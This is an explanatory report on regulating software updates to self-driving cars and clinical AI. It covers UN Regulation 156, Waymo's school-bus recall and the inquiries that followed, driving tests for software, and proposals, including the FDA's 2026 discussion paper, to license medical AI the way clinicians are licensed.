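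Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving after it has type approval, and a named company must answer for how it drives. The Act requires these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

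Germany has had a law on driverless vehicles since 2021. The federal motor transport authority permits the vehicle, and a state authority then approves the area where it may operate. A human supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely. The operator must also check the whole vehicle every 90 days, but this check follows the maker's manual, so it is closer to a car service than to an eye test or a driving test.

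In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not driving ability. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

States decide who may drive, and California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from another state agency. In October 2023, California suspended permits held by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. One of the state's reasons was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

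### What Regulation 156 requires

The UN has had rules for software updates since 2021. Regulation 156 covers ordinary cars as well as automated ones, and many of their updates are now over-the-air, meaning that the maker sends them wirelessly. According to the copy in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, the procedure works as follows:

1. The maker sets up a software update management system, a set of procedures for checking, recording and delivering updates. An approval authority assesses it and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years.
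2. The authority tests a vehicle of the type to verify that the maker has done what it documented.
3. For each update, the maker assesses whether it affects any system that needed approval. The maker must consider whether the update adds or alters functions, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle.
4. If the update affects the approval, the maker seeks an extension or a new approval.
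5. The maker gives the approved software an identification number, and must change that number whenever an update leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector can read it through the diagnostic port, the socket that garages use.
6. The maker keeps a register of all the software versions behind each number, along with their hashes or similar codes. It also records each update's purpose and whether it asked for approval.
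7. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

A car can have several of these numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Clarification of RXSWIN format* gives the example of RX79SWIN, which identifies the software relevant to Regulation 79, the UN's steering rules.

This makes silent changes much harder to hide than with a rented language model. The maker must document every update, and an authority that suspects something can compare the software in a car with the register. The hospital in the earlier examples can't make such a check because it has no register or port.

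The number stays the same when the maker decides that an update doesn't affect the approval. It is therefore not a configuration digest, and two cars with different software can show the same number. This avoids a new number for trivial changes, such as a corrected spelling mistake, but a roadside inspector sees only the changes that the maker considered important. To find the others, the inspector has to check the register, and needs a reason to do so.

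Makers that don't store the numbers on the vehicle must declare its software versions to the authority and update the declaration whenever a version changes. This is closer to reporting every update, but a working paper on the revised regulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, proposes dropping the repeated declarations because makers already list the versions in other approval documents.

The three-year certificate covers the maker's procedures, not the car's driving. RDW, the Dutch approval authority, audits those procedures before issuing the certificate and keeps checking them afterwards, according to its *Software updates*. An equivalent in aviation would be inspecting an airline's sickness procedures every three years and letting the airline decide which pilots need to see a doctor. If the certificate expires, vehicle types that are already approved stay approved.

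### A fault in an update

In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped for school buses but drove on too early, a fault that Waymo's assessment had missed. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is in.

Waymo described the cause in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that kept the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car to clear the way. A test of the old feature alone would have found nothing wrong, because nobody had changed that feature.

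The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. Police and school authorities issued citations for 12 more cases between 25 September and 14 November.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month while looking into a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release, and Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. The company decided on 2 December to conduct a recall and filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them had the new software by then, so the recall required no further repairs.

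Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the correction of the last car. That is quick compared with recalling thousands of cars to garages, but Waymo could have acted sooner by taking the cars off the road at school times. In a memo of 20 November, the Austin school district in Texas demanded that Waymo do this from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo "disagreed", a district official recalled in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district could not force Waymo to comply, since Texas barred local authorities from regulating driverless cars and at that time required no state permit for them.

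During two recalls in 2026, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive while it was still working on a repair. It limited freeway driving because the software could enter closed construction zones, according to NHTSA, and tightened its weather limits because cars could drive into floodwater, according to a separate NHTSA letter. These limits resemble a diver's certificate that allows only shallow water, except that Waymo set the limits itself.

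### Whether the correction worked

Waymo believed that the November update made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district told NHTSA about five more incidents that month. These incidents are weak evidence that the update failed, because the district counted from 5 November and some cars didn't get the new software until the 17th.

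Later incidents are harder to dismiss. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses of different makes. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, but two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year. Education Week (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, opened its own investigation on 23 January.

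One of the January violations had a different cause. On the 12th, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. This account comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus.

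The November correction could therefore have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this violation. For the purpose of any examination, the driver also includes the staff who assist the car, not just its software. A regulator who tested the car on a track with an alert engineer assisting it would learn little about how it performs with tired staff on a Monday morning.

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the correction, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether it was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the correction was supposedly complete. NHTSA keeps the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo says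 it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

Most of the incidents came after the correction, but the period after it was also much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, whereas roughly 35 school weeks passed between the correction and the new inquiry. If, to use invented numbers, there were 25 incidents before the correction and 26 after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by almost three quarters. The later incidents may also have been concentrated in the first few months and ended by further updates. Outsiders can't tell whether either happened without the dates of the incidents and the number of buses the cars met.

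Waymo's comparison with human drivers also omits the fair measure, which is violations per school bus encountered. Waymo's 24 illegal passes are a tiny share of the total for all drivers, which cameras on Austin's school buses put at a little over 7,000 a year, but Waymo also makes up a tiny share of the city's traffic.

The count also depends on whether each car is a driver or the software is one driver for all of them. Nearly all the cars had a clean record, but the software committed 24 violations in five months, and a person who did that would almost certainly lose their licence. Treating the software as the driver fits the cause better, since every car had the same fault, but it is unfair without an adjustment for distance, because no person drives thousands of cars at once.

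No independent examiner appears to have re-tested the updated driver before it returned to the roads. Waymo's recall report mentions "successful validation" but no outside tester, and federal law didn't require one. The session in the Austin car park was the nearest equivalent, but it took place after every car had the update, and Waymo's staff decided what to test.

Regulation 156 might not have changed this. If Waymo's cars had needed UN approval, the company would have had to assess whether the August release affected that approval. An engineer who saw only better traffic predictions could reasonably have concluded that the old test results still applied. The identification number would then have stayed the same, and the register would have helped investigators trace the fault after it appeared. Waymo would also have had to assess the November correction itself.

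### A driving test for software

Requiring the software to pass a driving test is an obvious way to take the decision away from the maker. Sivak and his Michigan colleague Brandon Schoettle argued for this in 2015. A human novice has to show a minimum level of competence before driving alone, and they saw no reason to exempt a machine. Makers use different sensors, maps and programs, so one car's good record is weak evidence of another's safety. Cameras can also work poorly in rain or snow. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, has likewise proposed adapting human licensing examinations, including the eye test, to autonomous vehicles.

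A test would also have political advantages. Most people understand what it means to fail a test, but few could judge a safety case of several hundred pages. An official examiner would see the car drive instead of relying only on the maker's account of how it drives. The examiner could also repeat the test after every major release, although human drivers almost never have to retake theirs.

Some places already require something similar of driverless cars. In Singapore, they must pass an assessment on a closed circuit before trials on public roads, which begin with a safety driver on board.

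Another proposal is a graduated licence, which many countries and states use to give new drivers their privileges in stages, perhaps with a supervisor at first and then alone but not late at night. Sivak and Schoettle rejected graduated licences for most automated vehicles, because software doesn't improve with practice as a teenager does. They made an exception for cars whose makers had limited them to certain conditions until a later version could handle more.

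A better argument for stages is that they let the regulator learn about the software, even if driving doesn't improve it. A year on quiet streets in good weather shows which mistakes the software makes while the consequences are still small. California's sequence of permits works this way, as did Waymo's expansion from suburban streets to freeways. Updates complicate this because new software may lack some of the old version's abilities, whereas a teenager who has earned the right to drive at night keeps the skills that earned it. The regulator must therefore decide whether updated software goes back to the first stage.

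The main objection to a driving test is that it measures very little by itself. A British test takes about 40 minutes and may include no fire engine, no flooded road and no child running after a ball. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, has pointed out that human applicants also bring a birth certificate. It proves that the applicant is a person of a certain age, who has spent years learning how children, dogs and puddles behave and who doesn't want to get hurt. The examiner checks only the driving skill added to that background. Software can have the skill without the background, so a pass is much weaker evidence of how it will handle situations that weren't in the test.

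The school bus fault illustrates this objection well. Waymo's August release would probably have passed an ordinary driving test, which has no school bus in it. Adding one bus wouldn't have helped much, because if the software drove on too early at one bus in 50 (an invented figure), the test would have missed the fault 98% of the time.

Advocates can reply that a test can be useful without proving safety, because a failure is informative even when a pass isn't. An examiner can also combine it with long drives in simulated traffic, as Liu and colleagues did. Software can also be given a much longer test than a human applicant would tolerate. A test with 149 school-bus encounters would reveal the one-in-50 fault with 95% probability and, at two minutes each, would take one car about five hours.

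The test would have to vary the school buses' positions, the surrounding traffic and how long the buses stood still, because Waymo's cars made errors only when their software determined that the cars were in the way. Someone would also have to think of including school buses in the test before the cars encountered children getting off one. The remote assistants would have to take the test too.

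## Proposals to license clinical AI as clinicians are licensed

Several American health researchers want regulators to license clinical AI much as they license newly trained doctors. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that uses part of this idea. These plans resemble a pilot's licence and proficiency checks more than a medical certificate, because a doctor's licence depends mainly on knowledge and skill, not on health.

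The proposals differ on whether a model, a finished product or a company would hold the licence. That choice largely determines whether an update would affect the licence.

### Examinations, a residency and a disciplinary board

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, whereas a single language model can be put to work on almost any medical question. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that such models strain the existing rules for medical software and that licensing would be more reliable. Their template is the licensing of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. As Penn LDI sets it out, the process has six parts:

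1. The AI passes "national board examinations", which are technical tests of predefined skills.
2. It completes a "residency", a supervised pilot in an accredited health system.
3. It receives a licence that specifies what it may do, for which patients, and how independently.
4. Each hospital's AI committee decides which of those functions to allow locally. The committee can withdraw one function or switch the system off if results fall below a threshold.
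5. The AI repeats updated benchmarks every year, and a board reviews its clinical results.
6. A board handles complaints. It can put the system on probation, demand a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke the licence. It also keeps a public database of disciplined models.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's April 2026 proposal is meant for more independent systems. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) quotes their argument that a shortage of clinicians creates urgent demand for AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case.

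Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. To work there, an AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would last one or two years and cover a defined role in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing on its own.

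A pass mark set at the median human score is stricter than the one people face, because about half of human candidates score below the median and most of them still become doctors. But in Bean and colleagues' British study, a model's score on licensing-exam questions hardly predicted how well its users did, so licensing decisions would have to rest mainly on the supervised period.

*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a third proposal, from Bakul Patel of Google, which develops AI models, and David Blumenthal of Harvard. They also want oversight to resemble clinicians' training and certification, with continuous learning, supervised practice and regular assessments.

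In Britain, a commission led by NHS doctors recommends that the medicines and devices regulator authorise new AI models in stages, starting under close supervision. The government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car.

### What an update would do to the licence

Penn LDI's outline of the Bressman proposal sets a date for retesting but no rule for model updates. Bergman did not mention one either when he described his own proposal to the institute. Patel and Blumenthal also want assessments at regular intervals, which leaves open what should happen if the model changes between two assessments.

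At the average rate Chauvin and colleagues measured, a model would change about 1.7 times during a two-year licence, though clinical products may change more or less often.

The disciplinary rules have the same gap. If a board orders a patch, the supplier has to release a version that nobody has examined, whereas a doctor the board sends for retraining returns with most of the same skills.

Repeating the whole process after every update would be slow. Suppose a board requires 300 reviewed cases without a serious error, enough to rule out an error rate of 1%. A clinic that sees 20 patients a day would need three weeks. If the supplier updated the model every month, the system would be under supervision about three quarters of the time. A human residency takes years, but a doctor normally completes it only once.

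Under the Bressman proposal, a developer would obtain the licence for its base model, according to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?*. A new base model would presumably need a new licence. A hospital that rewrote the system prompt would still be using a licensed model, so its own committee would have to notice any harm. Bergman's licence is tied to a role in a particular setting, so it comes closer to covering the system that patients encounter.

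A licence held by a company would be the least affected by updates. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for US state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The August version has three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy, and gives the state 90 days to decide on a complete application.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the September version. The company gets a two-year provisional licence, and a full one once its AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state misses the 90-day deadline, the company receives the provisional licence automatically on its own sworn statement. Lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither state passed one.

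A company's licence would probably remain valid even if it replaced every weight in its model, because it would still be the same company. This is closer to licensing an airline than to licensing its pilots. The automatic licence would also let an understaffed state approve companies it had never examined.

In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, rejects the idea that AI could hold a physician's licence. In October 2026 it published its own framework for AI that takes on clinical work. Nonalgorithmic notes that the framework uses the word "licensure" but defines it in a footnote as authorising an AI system for "a defined clinical capacity". The licence would therefore cover a function, and the system would have to keep demonstrating its performance to retain the licence.

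### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which contains 26 questions for the public. The FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change to the rules, and leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

Binding expectations may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance took several more years.

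The paper is still the most detailed official attempt to adapt the assessment of clinicians to software. Under its approach, the device maker would test "the final user-facing device, as configured", and not just the general-purpose foundation model it is built on. The test would therefore cover prompts, tools and filters.

The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, while telling a patient how to adjust their insulin is high risk, even though the device only gives advice.

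Testing would start with benchmarks. The FDA lists ten elements, from which a maker would choose those that fit the product:

| Area | Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Timely warnings, without sending everyone to hospital |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Resistance to manipulation, without needless refusals |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | No false confidence about disputed or outdated information |
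| Clinical skill | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, no premature diagnosis |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses by weight and kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clear language, empathy, no pressure on the patient |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Similar answers to repeated or reworded questions |
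| Generalisability | Patient groups | Performance across demographics, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Agents only | Acting in several steps | Safe plans, detection of tool errors, human checks before irreversible actions |

The calculation tests would suit the hospital dosing assistant well because they cover kidney function and confusion over units. A person or AI system independent of the device maker and the model's developer would have to mark the answers.

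Because benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real use, the FDA adds a second stage, clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, in increasing order of rigour:

1. The maker runs the device on records of real patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device works on live cases, but its answers do not affect care.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
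5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the fifth form, but the choice of form matters. A shadow deployment withholds the AI's advice from people, so it can't show how they would use it. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA acknowledges this problem and suggests that testers may sometimes have to assess the human and the AI as a team.

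It is also unclear how good a device has to be. It could be compared with a panel of qualified clinicians, a typical clinician, or the care a patient would get without the device. The last standard could be very low in Bergman's rural clinic, where patients may otherwise wait several weeks.

### Retesting, and changes by the model's developer

Under the FDA's ideas for the period after approval, the maker would repeat the benchmarks on a schedule (an interval rule) and after certain events, such as a change to the underlying model (a change rule). Independent clinicians could review samples of real cases, and the maker could watch for gradual decline in performance.

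The results from before the product went on sale would serve as the baseline. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that after a change to the model, the prompts or the safeguards, the maker could retest the same capabilities and compare the results with the baseline. A fixed baseline would also catch a series of small declines.

The FDA has not decided who would judge the new results. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from requiring the maker only to document the change in its own quality records to requiring the FDA's permission before the maker releases the new version. A predetermined change control plan could cover some updates, but Hall Render doubts that makers can specify changes to generative AI precisely enough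 in advance.

The FDA asks separately how device makers should detect changes by an outside model developer, which the makers may not know about. It mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, had suggested one technical control to the agency in 2024. The maker would rerun a performance test every night to check whether its cloud supplier had changed the model. Unlike log-probability tracking, this would measure how well the device does its job.

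The FDA also suggests a Foundation Model Device Master File. A master file is a confidential document that a supplier gives the agency, so that companies using the supplier's product can refer to it in their own applications without seeing it. For a foundation model, it could describe the training data, safeguards, known failures and results for different patient groups. It could also contain "update notification commitments", which are promises to announce changes to the model.

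If a supplier has filed such a promise and then replaces the model behind the dosing assistant, the assistant's maker should hear about it. If the notice comes early enough, the maker can rerun its tests on infants before doctors rely on the new version. One file could serve dozens of device makers, including small ones with no power to negotiate a contract.

A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to prove its own device safe. The main weakness is that filing would be voluntary, and the FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics replies that a file could help a developer win medical customers. The FDA could strengthen that incentive by demanding more evidence from makers whose supplier had filed nothing.

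Comments on the paper closed on 19 October 2026. In its response, the AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

### Is a clinician the right model?

In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye call the Bressman proposal a "clever thought experiment". They like its flexibility and point out that language models can make mistakes that resemble human ones, such as lapses in judgement. But they expect a central regulator will still have to test for harm before release. They also ask who would be liable for errors, and whether anyone could build a licensing body with enough expertise in AI.

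Under the proposal by Bressman and colleagues, the FDA could keep its current role before a system's release. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for restricted or higher-risk uses, while the developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy. They would ideally create a federal digital licensing board, but suggest that existing state medical boards could handle discipline. Those boards are used to judging doctors, and may find it hard to get the expertise to tell whether a dangerous answer came from the model, the hospital's prompt or a faulty laboratory tool.

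A more basic objection is that an examination designed for people may not measure anything useful in software. Koopman's point about driving tests applies here too, since medical examiners assume a great deal of knowledge that every human candidate has gained outside medical school. The FDA's benchmarks partly meet this objection because their consistency tests would involve asking an AI system the same question repeatedly in different words, which examiners don't do with medical students.

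Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, objects to treating AI agents as clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports his argument that an agent is "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in a day than any clinician. He wants independent checks of suppliers' promotional claims and attention to the conditions in which people use the product. His point about scale seems right, but it supports a stricter examination and doesn't rule out a licence.

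Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds little new in the FDA's approach. In her view, benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already carry out, and the new names may cause confusion. She also thinks the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a maker should write the requirements that determine the pass marks.

She is largely right about the individual tests, but a common examination could be new. Device makers now mostly design their own tests. Shared benchmarks would let the FDA compare scores across products and would make it easier to spot a product that got worse after an update while its competitors improved.

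### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours this. A pre-release study tests one version, often months before launch, while monitoring covers the versions patients encounter and reveals failures nobody thought to test for. Innolitics's clients would also benefit because they could start earning money sooner.

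A shorter test would let more bad systems reach patients. Suppose the FDA required a system to handle 60 cases without a failure instead of 300. A system that fails 4% of the time would almost never pass the longer test, but would pass the shorter one about 9% of the time. If it then handled 10,000 requests in its first week, it would fail on about 400. Clinicians could catch the problem early, but they would have to check the system's work promptly. In 200 of those requests, they would expect to find eight failures.

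The American Hospital Association warned the FDA, in comments reported by 24x7, that smaller and rural hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI systems. The problem is extreme at Bergman's rural clinic, which wants the AI because it has lost its doctors and so has few or none left to review the AI's cases. Clinicians elsewhere could review them remotely, but someone would have to pay for their time.

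Lenz doubts that the FDA would go through with the exchange. Its guidance already allows data collected after approval to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She thinks the suggested tests before sale fit within existing procedures, but the controls after sale, which would deal with updates, may need new legal powers.

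Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to grant such powers. They propose an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department. Fees from developers would fund the office, and its certification would bind the states. According to Global Relay, AI health companies are also lobbying for a national licence because they say state-by-state approval slows them down.

States were considering more than 250 AI bills when Penn LDI interviewed Bergman and Bressman, and Utah already allowed AI to prescribe some drugs. Bergman would let states set scope of practice and supervision rules, but not certify competence. That division makes sense for updates. A supplier can send a new model to every state on the same day, and if states certified competence, 50 boards would have to examine the same system or agree to trust one examiner.
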